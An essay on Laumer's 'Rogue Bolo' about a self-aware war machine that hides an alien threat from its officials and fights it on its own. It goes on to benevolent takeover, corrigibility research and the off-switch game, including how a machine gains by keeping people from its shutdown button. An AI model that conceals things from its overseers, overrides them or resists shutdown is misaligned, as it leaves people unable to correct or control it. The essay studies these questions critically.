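# Keith Laumer's Rogue Bolo (1986): a superintelligent war machine that acts on its own judgment

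## The book, its author and the Bolo machines

*Rogue Bolo* is a 1986 science fiction book by the American writer Keith Laumer (1925–1993). In Laumer's fiction, a Bolo is a giant armoured fighting vehicle, and the later models are self-aware and direct themselves. The title story is about one of these, Unit CSR, nicknamed Caesar. It is far more intelligent than the officials who built it, and it defies them to defend humanity from an alien threat. The officials call any Bolo that acts without or against orders "rogue", whatever its motive.

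*Rogue Bolo* is of interest to anyone who thinks about machine obedience because Caesar, its disobedient machine, is neither malicious nor broken. If it were either, it would be easy to conclude that it should have obeyed. In *Who Guards the Guards?* (2016), a review of the Bolo stories, the retired reserve officer Alan Brown describes a machine that is nearly omnipotent, insubordinate, much cleverer than the people around it, and loyal throughout to their better interests. The story therefore raises the questions of whether a machine that overrides people for their own good has taken power from them, and whether a machine that knows better should still obey. Laumer wrote it as a farce and doesn't argue for an answer to either question.

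### Two stories and a mock history

*Rogue Bolo* is a collection, although G. W. Thomas calls it a novel in *Bolos*, a survey of Laumer's original tales. It contains the novella "Rogue Bolo", the story "Final Mission", and "A Short History of the Bolo Fighting Machines", an essay that treats the invented machines as historical fact. Only the novella concerns Caesar. "Final Mission" features a different Bolo on a backwater planet, and Brown says it was included to bring the volume closer to the length of a novel. The "Short History" had already appeared in Laumer's 1976 collection *Bolo*, according to Author Wars' *A Short History of the Bolo Fighting Machines*, an entry in an online bibliography.

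Baen Books first published an excerpt in the Winter 1985 volume of the anthology *Far Frontiers*, according to Author Wars' *Rogue Bolo (excerpt)*. The paperback followed in January 1986 at $2.95, according to Author Wars' *Rogue Bolo*. In June 1990 Baen combined it with the 1976 collection in *The Compleat Bolo*. Author Wars' *The Compleat Bolo* notes that the table of contents lists the novella as "Rogue Bolo, Book I" and "Final Mission" as "Rogue Bolo, Book II". Caesar does not appear in Book II, although the new labels suggest one story in two parts. The stories in the 1986 book share little more than a kind of machine, though SF Encyclopedia's *Laumer, Keith* describes them as linked. FictionDB's *Rogue Bolo* lists two reissues under the original title, an Orion ebook in March 2016 and a Phoenix Pick hardcover in February 2020.

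Thomas also says that Laumer expanded *Rogue Bolo* from "Field Test", a 1976 story. This is doubtful, because by Thomas's own summary "Field Test" has a different Bolo fighting a human enemy, the People's Republic, in a different war. The two works are similar in form, since Laumer built both out of memos, letters and conversations.

The publisher's sales copy may also be misleading. Baen's blurb for Laumer's *The Compleat Bolo* (1990) opens with the question "can you trust those who are your servants not to turn on you?" and then describes a Bolo whose war plan doesn't take humanity into account. If Brown is right about Caesar's loyalty, that is close to the opposite of what happens in the novella.

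### An officer and diplomat who made fun of officials

Laumer had worked in the institutions he mocked. He served in the army from 1943 to 1945 and in the air force from 1953 to 1956, then joined the US Foreign Service, and returned to the air force as a captain in 1960. Besides the Bolos, he is best known for Retief, an interstellar diplomat whom SF Encyclopedia describes as mediating between alien peoples and his own bumbling superiors. Baen Books, in a note on the author, praises the stories for skewering "the bureaucratic mentality, whether human or alien".

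Laumer had been making fun of foolish officials for a quarter of a century before "Rogue Bolo". The comedy therefore assumes that the people in the novella are unfit to command a Bolo, so their failures are not evidence about human overseers in general.

SF Encyclopedia describes the typical hero of Laumer's novels as a frustrated, competent loner who discovers that he is superior to everyone else, at times to a godlike degree, and who then often takes over the ordinary world from behind the scenes. It calls this wish-fulfilment. The entry does not connect this hero to Caesar, but Caesar looks like a machine version of him. That is a reason to ask whether readers approve of Caesar for what he does or because Laumer had long since taught them to cheer for this type of hero.

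In 1971 Laumer had a stroke. He returned to writing, but Thomas reports that some critics find the later work less sharp, and Brown says the illness affected his writing profoundly. Both connect the stroke with the odd construction of "Rogue Bolo", a string of letters, notes, transcripts and messages that Brown finds at times "more like a detailed outline than a finished work". The reader has to piece the events together from these documents, and some of the humour is at the expense of the people who wrote them. Thomas also allows that Laumer may have been responding to the New Wave, the 1960s movement whose writers thought adventure science fiction was passé. John Brunner had used a similar technique in *The Sheep Look Up* (1972), borrowing it from John Dos Passos. The timing supports the stroke as the cause, since "Field Test" and "Rogue Bolo" both came after it. But Laumer published "Final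 Mission" in the same volume, and Thomas thinks that story shows him doing what he did best. Probably nobody can settle the cause now.

### From crewed tank to self-directing mind

Laumer numbers his Bolos by Mark, and higher Marks are later and more capable. The earliest are large tanks with powered equipment that lets a smaller crew run them. They are built in Detroit, and in Laumer's *The Night of the Trolls* (1963) the hero climbs into a Mark III past a steel plate that reads "Bolo Division of General Motors Corporation". A Mark III can patrol a perimeter or carry out a stored instruction by itself, but it does not think.

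The "Short History" describes the next stage of development, and Hachette's *Rogue Bolo*, the publisher's page for the 2016 ebook, reproduces the most relevant passage. The Mark XV Model M, of the twenty-fifth century, was the first Bolo that could normally operate with nobody on board. It stayed in service on remote worlds for more than two hundred years. It was automatic but not independent, and evidently still took guidance from an operator elsewhere, because the generals complained that its successor did not.

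All this time military leaders worried that an enemy might capture a Bolo and use it, since the machine would obey anyone who got hold of the controls. The remedy was the Mark XX Model B, called the Tremendous, which directed itself and was also, "quite incidentally", self-aware. The High Command had little enthusiasm for it, and its members "now professed to believe" that a Bolo without an operator might run amok.

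Laumer played this for laughs. "Professed" hints that the generals had other reasons for disliking a tank that did not need them, and "quite incidentally" makes the creation of a mind sound like a minor change. He does not spell out the real difficulty behind the joke. A Bolo is safe from capture only if it can refuse an order from the wrong person. To do that, it must judge for itself who the right person is and perhaps what that person is entitled to ask. A machine that can make those judgments can also make them against its owners. The generals could easily have reduced either risk, but with this design at least, reducing the danger of capture increased the danger that a Bolo would refuse its own side. Later Marks were more independent still, and the Mark XXXIII, the last of the line, was wholly self-willed.

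### Control in the earlier stories

Laumer had been writing about Bolos since "Combat Unit" in 1960, and several of the stories are about who, if anyone, controls the machine.

"The Night of the Trolls" is about access to Bolos. About eighty years after a war, a Mark II still guards a ruined launch site against anyone without the right electronic pass. A local warlord cannot get within fifty yards of the Mark III at his own gate, because a man he murdered had set it to fire on him. He needs the hero, whose pass the machine will accept, and once the hero has cancelled the setting, the warlord drives the Bolo off to war. The story shows why the High Command fears capture, since anyone who gets into the cockpit of an unthinking Bolo can control it.

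In "The Last Command" (1967), construction work wakes a damaged, radioactive Bolo that its own side buried decades before. The machine is still loyal, but it mistakes a nearby city for an enemy fortress and heads towards it. Only an elderly veteran is in a position to talk it out of the attack.

In "Field Test" (1976), a Bolo behaves better than anyone expected, but its commanders still fail to predict what it will do. They send the new self-directing machine into battle out of desperation, and observers are sure that it will retreat under nuclear bombardment to save itself. Instead it advances, breaks the enemy line and wins the battle, but is fatally damaged. When the project manager asks why it did not pull back, it answers, "For the honor of the regiment". Brown calls this "a triumph of military virtues over common sense".

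Some critics read the Bolo stories as being about soldiers. Short SF Reviews' *The Last Command by Keith Laumer* (2022) notes that the editors of one anthology took that story to be about veterans and the soldier's sense of duty, and Thomas sees the abandoned tanks as an analogy for public indifference to old soldiers. This reading is natural, but it complicates any lesson about control. Readers who see a Bolo as a neglected veteran will tend to trust it as they would a veteran who has earned that trust, but a new kind of machine has no service record for a commander to judge it by.

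### Military virtues where Asimov has laws

Bolos are usually compared with Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, which obey Three Laws. A robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the First Law. It must protect its own existence, unless that conflicts with either of the other two. Brown points out that Laumer's stories have no such laws, and that rules against harming humans would be "wildly inappropriate" in a weapon of war. The builders instead program Bolos to respect the classic military virtues, which Brown lists as honour, camaraderie, bravery and dedication.

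Asimov's laws differ from virtues in structure as well as content. The laws are ranked, so the designer has decided in advance that obedience comes below human safety and above the robot's survival. Virtues have no set ranking, so when honour conflicts with an order, the machine has to work out which matters more, and the commander finds out afterwards. In "Field Test" this does the commanders no harm, because honour and the mission happen to require the same action.

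Brown's list also omits obedience. That is weak evidence, since the list is a reviewer's summary and a soldier's dedication ordinarily includes following orders. But a soldier can be dedicated to a commander, to a regiment or to the people both exist to protect, and in "Rogue Bolo" the commanders and the people need different things. Asimov's laws may not have prevented the trouble either. The First Law forbids a robot to stand by while humans come to harm, and in "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) Asimov imagined machines that quietly manage the world economy for that reason.

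### Terms for what Caesar might be doing

Later writers on machine intelligence use terms that help in thinking about Laumer's farce. A *superintelligence* is a mind that far exceeds the best human minds at nearly every task. By Brown's description, Caesar is at least close to this. The Bolos of "The Night of the Trolls" are far from it, since they can do only rudimentary jobs without an operator. A Bolo's basic danger therefore does not come from its intelligence.

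In a *benevolent takeover*, a machine seizes decisive power over people, without their consent, in order to benefit them. "Benevolent" describes only the aim, so a machine that seized power to help people and then made their lives worse would still fit the definition. Refusing one order would not fit it, because a refusal can leave the people who gave the order in charge of everything else.

*Corrigibility* is a machine's disposition to let its legitimate overseers correct it, stop it or shut it down, even when it disagrees. Disagreement matters here because a machine that accepts shutdown only when it agrees has kept the decision for itself. Laumer had come close to this idea in "A Relic of War" (1969), in which an old Bolo named Bobby sits on a town green as a kind of mascot. A government agent arrives to destroy him over the townspeople's objections. When an enemy relic from the same battlefield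 wakes and attacks, Bobby saves the town. The agent still goes ahead, and Bobby, who has just shown he can still fight, accepts his death, as Thomas puts it, "bravely as a soldier should".

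## What the machine called Caesar does in the story

In "Rogue Bolo", an Empire rules a future Earth and builds an enormous new Bolo there. The machine works out that aliens are about to attack, decides that it can't trust the people in charge of it, and sets out to defend humanity without them. Brown summarises the plot in a few sentences and describes almost no individual scenes. Goodreads reviewers add some details, but their comments are casual and don't always agree.

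### The plot

The nickname "Caesar" comes from the letters of Unit CSR. The Bolo in "Final Mission" also gets its name from its unit letters. A reader on PaperBackSwap, a used-book exchange site, identifies it as Unit JNA, or "Johnny". Laumer may have enjoyed choosing the name Caesar, since Julius Caesar took power in Rome by marching his army against his own government.

Two Goodreads readers describe the opening differently. One says Caesar struggles to get itself finished and fully operational because it has figured out that an invasion is coming. The other, Jeremy, says the new Bolo is already in field trials when it receives odd signals from space. Both may be describing the same events, since a weapon still in trials is not yet fully operational. But if the first reader is right, Caesar learns of the invasion while it still needs its builders to complete it, which could affect how much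 it is willing to tell them.

Brown writes that Caesar "quickly realizes that its human masters are not to be trusted", and that after this "the tail begins to wag the dog". He calls the machine insubordinate, so it presumably disobeys somebody, but he doesn't list any orders that it refuses or evades. The PaperBackSwap reader says only that it proceeds in a mysterious "rogue" manner. The officials also use "rogue" for a Bolo that acts without orders, so Caesar could be called rogue without refusing a direct command.

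The aliens apparently notice that something is resisting them. Philip, another Goodreads reader, complains that Laumer writes alien speech in capitals, and quotes an order to send out troops and find "the audacious entity which dares interfere with my exalted will". The entity is probably Caesar. If so, the alien commander is as pompous as the human officials and knows no more than they do about what the Bolo is doing.

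According to Brown, Caesar becomes humanity's only defence against the aliens. Brown doesn't say how it wins or whether it rules anyone afterwards.

### Caesar's powers and the chance of stopping it

Caesar can draw conclusions that its makers miss and can fight an alien race without their help. Brown finds its powers "rather implausible" and thinks the later Bolos are closer to allegory than to a forecast of tank technology. The Bolo in "Field Test" won its battle but did not survive it. Because Caesar is nearly omnipotent, it is a less useful guide to what a real machine could do, since a real machine acting alone would be much more likely to fail.

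None of the reviewers mentions Caesar injuring a human being. Even a short summary would probably mention a massacre, but an invasion could easily involve casualties that a reviewer of a farce might not mention.

It is also unclear whether anyone could have stopped Caesar. According to a description on PaperBackSwap, the High Command's greatest fear was that nothing could stop a "fully-functional" rogue Bolo. If that fear was justified, the officials' best chance would have come before Caesar was finished, when halting the work might have been enough. But they would have needed a reason to halt it, and Caesar may not have done anything alarming by then.

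Later writers in the Bolo series gave the machines a kill switch, a program that erases a Bolo's mind if it refuses an authorised order. In David Weber's "Miles to Go" (1995), the program kills Nike, a loyal Bolo, because she won't obey a traitorous officer. Brown mentions no such device in "Rogue Bolo". If Caesar had carried one, its first refusal of an authorised order might have left Earth undefended.

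### Why Caesar does not warn its commanders

Caesar doesn't tell its commanders about the threat, which is the strangest part of the plot. A warning would seem to do Caesar very little harm, and it might have stopped them from treating the machine as a rogue.

Brown's remark that Caesar finds its masters untrustworthy comes closest to an explanation. It explains why Caesar would not leave the defence of Earth to them, but not why it kept silent, because it could have warned them and still fought the aliens in its own way.

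Caesar's distrust of the officials would give it a reason to stay silent if they could do harm with the warning. They might take talk of unseen invaders as a sign that the new machine was faulty and shut it down, or they might carelessly let the enemy learn what Caesar knew. The risk of a shutdown would be greatest while Caesar was unfinished. Once it was complete and nearly omnipotent, it would have had much less to fear from the generals. So the more literally one takes Brown's description of its powers, the harder it is to see why it would keep the secret for long.

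Brown's review doesn't attribute any of this reasoning to Caesar or say whether the machine ever gives a reason of its own. Laumer may just have needed the secret for the comedy. If the generals knew about the invasion and believed in it, they would have much less cause to panic about their own tank, and much of the farce would disappear. That is a good reason for a comic writer, but it makes Caesar a weaker example of justified disobedience. Anyone who uses the story as such an example has to assume that a warning would have failed, even though Caesar may never have tried one.

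### How the form lets readers know its motives

Laumer tells the story in fragments, with no narrator to connect them. Philip describes single-paragraph snippets of dialogue from generals, senators, factory workers, terrorists and aliens, along with the Bolo's inner monologue. Jeremy mentions recorded conversations and newsreels, and says the book reads as if someone were trying to piece the incident together years later. Another Goodreads reader says the book is mostly about what goes on around the Bolo, which suggests that Caesar is absent from much of it.

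Readers therefore know much more than the officials. A general in the story can see what Caesar does and hear what it chooses to say. Readers can also follow its thoughts and listen to the aliens, so they know that the enemy is real and that the machine means to fight it. Brown has all of this information when he describes Caesar as unwaveringly loyal.

The officials know much less. They have built an extremely powerful weapon, and it has started doing things they didn't order and hasn't told them why. A disloyal Bolo preparing to attack them might look much the same at first. Laumer makes these officials fools, but a sensible general with the same information would have worried too.

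Laumer had used a Bolo's thoughts before in "Combat Unit", which he told entirely from the viewpoint of a disabled Bolo that alien scientists are trying to experiment on. The characters who misjudge that machine are its enemies, and the reader is happy to see them surprised, whereas in "Rogue Bolo" the people who misjudge Caesar are on its own side.

If a later investigator collected the letters and recordings, as Jeremy suggests, that person could have obtained Caesar's private thoughts only from Caesar. The best evidence of its good intentions would then be its own word. Laumer probably didn't intend readers to worry about this. Readers of fiction normally accept a character's inner monologue as honest, and nothing in Brown's review suggests that Caesar is deceiving them.

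Some of the fragments seem to be there for their own sake. Philip picks out remarks on the unpredictability of artificial intelligence, on plastics with the properties of metal, and on isolated terrorist attacks as the best way to fight a far stronger military power. He doesn't explain what the terrorists want or whether Caesar has anything to do with them.

### Which Mark, and which aliens

Accounts also conflict over whether Caesar is a Mark XX or a Mark XXX. The Mark XX was the first self-directing Bolo, so if Caesar is one, the officials have no experience of such machines and some excuse for being nervous. If Caesar is a Mark XXX, the army has used several generations of self-directing Bolos and has a record to judge them by.

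Jeremy calls Caesar a Mark XX but adds "I believe", and another Goodreads reader calls it the first autonomous Bolo. The PaperBackSwap reader's label, "Mark XXX Model CSR", is more specific and explains the nickname. Baen's blurb for *The Compleat Bolo* also mentions a Mark XXX, and its Terran Empire setting fits Brown's description of Caesar's Earth.

The other answer may come from publishers' descriptions of the book. Hachette's page for *Rogue Bolo* quotes the passage on the Mark XX, and anyone who read that first would expect the novella to be about a Mark XX. Laumer had also already sent a new self-directing Bolo into battle in "Field Test". That doesn't settle the question, because Brown always had the impression that Laumer worked without a fixed future history, so he could easily have introduced the first self-directing Bolo twice. Caesar is probably a Mark XXX, but there is little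 evidence.

The enemy's identity is even less certain. In Baen's blurb, the enemy is the Deng, an alien species that appears in several Bolo stories, and they are expanding into human space. In the version on Goodreads' page for *The Compleat Bolo*, they invade Earth. Brown doesn't name the aliens that Caesar fights. The Deng look like spiders, and one reader of the 1986 book says that the old museum Bolo in "Final Mission" faces the return of the "spooders" it fought two hundred years before. The Deng may therefore belong to that story, and the blurb's writer may have combined it with Caesar's.

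### The war plan in the blurb

According to Baen's blurb, the Bolo's war plan ignores humanity. This could mean that the machine does not consult people, or that it does not care what happens to them. The first meaning fits Brown's account fairly well, because Caesar acts without its masters' agreement, but the second contradicts what he says about its loyalty. A buyer would most naturally take the second meaning, especially since the blurb asks whether the Bolo is "mankind's worst enemy".

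The Goodreads description of the 1986 paperback is similarly ambiguous. In it, danger threatens the human race when a self-directed fighting machine "begins to strike out on its own", and the danger could be the machine or the aliens. Both descriptions present the book as a story of machine revolt without revealing that the machine is loyal. One reader, Marshall Clowers, writes that only one of the two Bolos in the book really went rogue, "and even then, he was just doing his job".

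Baen also claims in its blurb that the Mark XXX "controls the galaxy". Brown makes no such claim about Caesar, and sales copy is poor evidence of who governs at the end of the novella.

### "Final Mission"

The other story in the volume has a much more conventional hero. A Bolo called Johnny has stood for years in the museum of a small town on an outpost planet, where people assume that it no longer works. When aliens break the treaty that ended the last war, Johnny reactivates and saves the town. Brown describes venal officials, an inept militia and one disrespected former soldier who comes out of retirement to help. Johnny and Caesar both protect people who don't appreciate them, but Johnny has an experienced soldier on its side and an enemy that the townspeople can see, so it has less need to act in secret.

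### Critical reception

Jackson Houser reviewed the book for *Fantasy Review* in April 1986, according to Author Wars. Brown, a later critic, finds the novella coherent but compares it to an outline, which is a serious complaint about a work of this kind. Characters who appear only in brief messages have little chance to develop, and the officials may be no more than targets for jokes. Brown also notes that Laumer gave up the serious tone of the other Bolo stories. His warmest praise in the same review is for "The Last Command", which moved him as a teenager and again as an old military retiree.

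Readers on Goodreads are kinder to the book as a whole. Of about 450 ratings, nearly three quarters are four or five stars, though these cover both stories and probably come mostly from people who already like Bolos. The written comments are more divided. Jeremy thinks the novella's form is an interesting idea but finds the result disjointed, and he calls the volume easily the weakest Bolo book he has read. Another had trouble with the jumps between dates and preferred the second half. Philip would throw away "Final Mission" because of its rustic dialect but thinks the Caesar story has "some interesting things going on".

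Brown's view of the machines is more cautious than the excerpt used to promote the book suggests. On its page for *The Compleat Bolo*, the literary agency JABberwocky quotes him as saying that Laumer's speculations "give us much to think about", but omits the rest of the sentence from his review, which mentions the strengths of such machines and, "more importantly", their dangers. Brown admires the Bolos' loyalty and wisdom, but he doubts that anyone will ever build a machine with as much of either.

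## Whether Caesar's conduct amounts to a benevolent takeover

The officials' word "rogue" covers three kinds of conduct that deserve very different responses. A Bolo could refuse an order without changing anyone's authority. It could act alone in an emergency, perhaps with no order to refuse, and report back afterwards. Or it could take lasting power over people, and only this would be a takeover. A pilot who declines to bomb a village is disobedient, and a neighbour who breaks down a door to put out a fire is acting alone in an emergency, but neither takes lasting power over anyone.

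Caesar almost certainly acts alone in an emergency, and it is probably disobedient too. The emergency is a weaker excuse for Caesar than for the neighbour, who has no time to find the owner, because Caesar seems to learn of the invasion early enough to tell somebody. It is harder to say whether Caesar also takes lasting power.

### Four tests for a takeover

To decide whether Caesar's conduct amounts to a benevolent takeover, it helps to ask whether the machine gains decisive power, whether people consent, whether they can take the power back, and whether the machine gives it up when the danger ends. These questions are not Laumer's, and no critic seems to have applied them to the novella.

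By Brown's account, Caesar has more than enough power to take over, and the officials seem to end up reacting to its decisions. But that doesn't mean it rules, since most armies could overthrow their governments and don't. Caesar decides how to fight the aliens, which must be the most important decision on Earth at the time, but Brown doesn't report that it decides anything else, such as the laws or who sits in the senate.

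People can't consent to Caesar's plan, because Caesar tells nobody about the threat. They would presumably have agreed to be defended, since they built a Bolo, but not necessarily to let it choose when and how. It is also unclear whose consent would count. No Goodreads reviewer mentions whether the Empire's officials were elected. If they weren't, Caesar takes the decision from rulers who may have had little right to it, but the public still doesn't get to make it.

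None of the reviewers says whether people could have taken power back from Caesar, but Brown remarks that it is "a good thing for the humans" that the machine stays loyal, which suggests they had little else to protect them. The philosopher Philip Pettit argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that someone with a kindly master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. By that standard, people on Caesar's Earth have lost some freedom even if the machine never gives them an order.

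In emergencies, the Roman Republic gave a dictator command for up to six months and expected him to give up power once the danger had passed. Julius Caesar accepted the title for life in 44 BC, and a group of senators murdered him soon afterwards. No reviewer describes what Laumer's Caesar does after the war, including whether it gives up power. The reader who thought it was "just doing his job" may have meant that it went back to taking orders, but that is a lot to read into a casual remark.

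On this evidence, "benevolent takeover" is too strong. Caesar makes one enormous decision in people's place, without their consent but for their benefit. If it then returned to the army's control, "unauthorised defence" would describe its conduct better. "Benevolent takeover" would fit if Caesar went on making such decisions for people who couldn't stop it.

### Three earlier machines that did take over

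In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots called humanoids arrive in a small town with a directive to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They do every chore better than a person can, then forbid anything that might cause an injury, including driving a car and using most tools. They give drugs or brain surgery to people who stay unhappy. Their inventor tries and fails to destroy the central machinery that runs them. They then operate on him, leaving him content and no longer believing that he invented them. People in the story stay healthy and comfortable but are allowed to do very little, and they eventually lose the ability to object.

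The computers in Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) are much gentler. Four Machines run the world economy, and the head of the world government notices small errors, such as a surplus of steel and a delayed canal. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin works out that the Machines are causing the errors on purpose, to ease their opponents out of influential jobs. They have stretched Asimov's First Law so that it protects humanity as a whole. Humanity loses the final say over its future and hardly notices, and Calvin thinks the Machines won't explain themselves because an explanation would hurt people's pride.

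D. F. Jones's *Colossus* (1966) has the most brutal of these machines. The American president gives control of the country's nuclear missiles to a computer designed to be impossible to switch off. Colossus links up with its Soviet counterpart, and when the two governments cut the link, the machines launch missiles to make them restore it. Colossus then rules openly by threat, keeps its creator under constant watch and promises an end to war. People get peace but lose their political independence, their privacy and in some cases their lives.

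Asimov's Machines are the most similar to Caesar, because both keep quiet about what they are doing and why. But Caesar's job can end, because its enemy comes from outside and can be driven off. The humanoids protect people from their own accidents, and Colossus protects them from their own wars, so their jobs never end and they never reach a point when they can hand power back.

Laumer also seems not to show what life is like under Caesar's protection. Reviewers mention nobody who has to live with Caesar in peacetime, and readers can easily approve of a machine when no sympathetic character is worse off because of its help.

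### The case for a benevolent takeover

The best argument for a benevolent takeover starts with a disaster that self-government would not survive. If aliens kill everyone, nobody is left to choose better rulers. The argument also assumes that the present rulers are too corrupt or incompetent to respond, that they can't see the threat and nobody can convince them in time, and that a better-informed guardian can see it and stop it. Under those conditions, leaving the decision with the rulers would not protect anyone's freedom for long.

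Laumer's farce makes most of this easy to accept. One Goodreads reader, Mitch Fountain, complains about the "very simplistic political characters" in the first part of the book, and rulers like that have a weak case for staying in power. Brown's reading of the Bolo stories as a whole is more balanced. He thinks Laumer was warning against giving machines the power of life and death, while also making clear that humans handle it badly.

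Even if every part of the argument holds, it justifies only a rescue. Once the aliens have lost, the unseen threat is gone, and few people think incompetent rulers are reason enough to give somebody cleverer permanent control. A defender of permanent rule would therefore have to show that some danger persists.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), once argued from a danger of that kind in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), which considers a future with many independent superintelligences, each running its own community. He thought that one of them would sooner or later attack the rest, just as anyone who keeps turning over cards eventually reaches the ace of spades. If defences were good enough to prevent that, he argued, a cruel ruler could torture trillions of victims behind them and nobody could intervene.

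Yudkowsky's answer was the "Sysop", a single friendly superintelligence that would act as an operating system for the whole solar system. It would leave people alone unless they tried to harm someone, in which case the attempt would fail, much as a computer refuses an illegal operation. Each person could choose between uploading their mind to a computer and staying on Earth as they were. The AI would decide whether to have a Sysop at all, without a vote, by working out whether the arrangement really was best.

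Yudkowsky thought the AI should acquire this power as fast as it could. He argued that people fear power because humans evolved a tendency to abuse it, and that a designed mind need not share that tendency. He admitted that his conclusion would fail if other minds were corruptible too. In the same work, while opposing government regulation of AI, he wrote that "I have a bright idea, so give me power over others" tends to work badly as a social process. He exempted a friendly AI from this rule only because he believed it would lack the human tendency to abuse power.

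A similar argument appears in the Goodreads comments under *Manny's review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which discusses a 2025 book on superintelligence. One commenter argues that a superintelligent ruler "would have no ego", so it wouldn't favour itself, its family or its nation, and would listen to people who disagreed. Another objects that this is a benevolent dictator and that its supporters should at least call it one. The first commenter's argument has some merit, because selfishness is a common cause of bad government, but it isn't the only cause. Williamson's humanoids have no ego either, and they ruin people's lives by following a well-meant instruction too far.

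Yudkowsky's 2001 work lists fiction with relevant plots, by writers such as Vernor Vinge, Greg Egan and Terry Pratchett. Laumer isn't on the list, and neither are Williamson, Asimov and Jones. Writers on AI don't seem to have discussed *Rogue Bolo*, and there is no reason to think it influenced them.

### Objections, and what a defender can answer

John Stuart Mill argued in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) that a good despot would do harm even if every decision was right. He thought that people with no part in public decisions would stop thinking about them, which would weaken their minds and characters.

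When the politician protests to Asimov's Calvin that humanity has lost its say in its own future, she replies that it never had one, because it was always at the mercy of economic and social forces it didn't understand. That overstates the case, since voters who misunderstand the economy can still vote out a government but not the Machines. Yudkowsky's early work suggests a better reply, which is that an all-powerful guardian needn't meddle. If Caesar only fought off invasions, people would have plenty left to govern, though Caesar would still decide what counted as an invasion.

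Another problem is what to do if the guardian makes a mistake or its values change. A defender can say that a wise guardian would carefully preserve its values. Yudkowsky also proposed a safeguard for an AI still in development: if it made 50,000 improvements to itself without the programmers checking on it, it would stop pursuing further growth and call them. This safeguard works only while the AI wants it to, and Yudkowsky acknowledged the limits of any such device, writing, "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost."

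A better defense is that extinction has no remedy either. This reply is strong when the alternative is an alien invasion that would kill everyone, but much weaker when the alternative is ordinary misgovernment, which people can usually survive and later correct.

The hardest objection to answer is that nobody outside the machine can check whether it is good. Brown begins his review with the old Latin question of who guards the guards. He writes that armies need outside controls, although in the best possible world loyalty and honour would themselves restrain armed people. Caesar's loyalty is apparently the only restraint on it. The podcast Clearer Thinking raises a similar worry about real AI systems, that if people can't reliably inspect a machine's goals, its obedience may be only superficial.

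Human rulers depend on soldiers and officials who can refuse to carry out their orders. Caesar needs nobody's help, so nobody can restrain it by refusing. This difference weakens a possible defense of Caesar, that people also judge human rulers by their actions because they can't observe their motives. Caesar's good conduct is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a hostile machine would have every reason to behave well until it was too strong to stop.

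### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) briefly recounts how Yudkowsky's view changed. He set out to build a superintelligence in 2000, realised in 2001 that it would not necessarily be friendly, and realised in 2003 that making it friendly would be hard. *Creating Friendly AI*, published in June 2001, seems to belong between the last two steps. By then he thought friendliness needed careful design, but he expected it to take no more than a tenth of the programming effort that went into the rest of the AI. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he recalled realising that he had to stop and say, "I'm not ready."

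By 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, were arguing that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die. They expect such a machine to pursue strange preferences until humanity is extinct, without hating people. They also criticise company founders who worry about the wrong people "having" a superintelligence, because they think the machine would be the only winner of the race to build it. Their objection to a benevolent takeover is more basic than Mill's. Mill rejected even a good despot, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares think that no one can currently build a good one.

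Yudkowsky seems to have changed his mind about the odds more than about the ideal. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), he wrote that none of the difficulties he listed would be impossible to solve given a hundred years and unlimited retries. But he expects people to get only one critical try, and he thinks they are not on course to be ready for it. His warnings are a good reason not to build a Caesar, but they don't settle whether people should accept the rule of one that really was good.

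## Whether a machine that knows better should still obey

Caesar's builders have to decide how obedient to make it before they know whether its judgment is good. Unlike readers, they can't follow its thoughts, and the same rule will apply if the Bolo they have built is loyal but mistaken, or only seems loyal. They therefore need a rule that works well across all the machines they might have built, even though it may work badly for Caesar.

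A machine can disobey by refusing to carry out an order or by refusing to let people stop it. A Bolo that won't fire on a city but lets its commander switch it off has disobeyed him and still left him in control. A machine is corrigible if it lets people stop and correct it, so a corrigible machine can refuse some orders.

### What corrigibility asks of a machine

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets out what such a machine would have to do. It must tolerate, and preferably help with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it must not manipulate or deceive them. It should repair any safety measure that breaks, or at least tell somebody, and it must preserve people's ability to correct both it and any new machines it builds. Caesar's silence about the invasion arguably counts as deception, and it certainly leaves the officials unable to correct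 a plan they don't know about.

A machine like this is hard to build because almost any goal gives a machine a reason to keep running, even if it has no fear of death. It will usually achieve less of its goal if somebody switches it off. Knowing that its makers meant to give it a different goal doesn't help, since it still acts on the goal it has.

Soares and colleagues show that rewarding a machine for shutting down when somebody presses a button can give it an incentive to control whether the button is pressed. If shutting down is worth less to the machine than carrying on, it gains by keeping people away from the button, and if shutting down is worth more, it gains by getting them to press it, perhaps by behaving alarmingly. In a simple case, making the two equally valuable removes both incentives, but the researchers knew of no design that met all their requirements. They also thought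 it unwise to build a machine that has an incentive to resist and then add restraints, which they compared to fixing a toaster that burns bread by installing a refrigerating element.

### Why a machine might accept an off switch

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues looked for a machine that would have its own reasons to let people stop it. In their model, a robot wants to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. It can carry out its plan at once, switch itself off, or tell the human its plan and wait while she decides whether to stop it.

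Let U be the plan's value to the human, and switching the robot off be worth 0. If the robot acts at once, it yields E[U], the average of U over everything the robot thinks possible. If the robot waits for her decision and she judges perfectly, she allows the plan when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting yields E[max(U, 0)]. This is never less than E[U], because her veto replaces every loss with 0 and leaves the gains unchanged. For example, if a plan is equally likely to be worth +10 or −6, acting yields 2 on average and waiting yields 5.

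The robot gains by waiting because it learns something about U from her decision. If it is already certain of U, it gains nothing by waiting, and if she also sometimes makes mistakes, it may do better to act without her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error.

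Caesar fits this model badly. In the model, the human knows what the plan is worth and the robot doesn't. Caesar and the officials presumably agree that an alien conquest would be bad, but Caesar knows more about whether aliens are coming, so from its point of view the officials are too poorly informed to overrule it.

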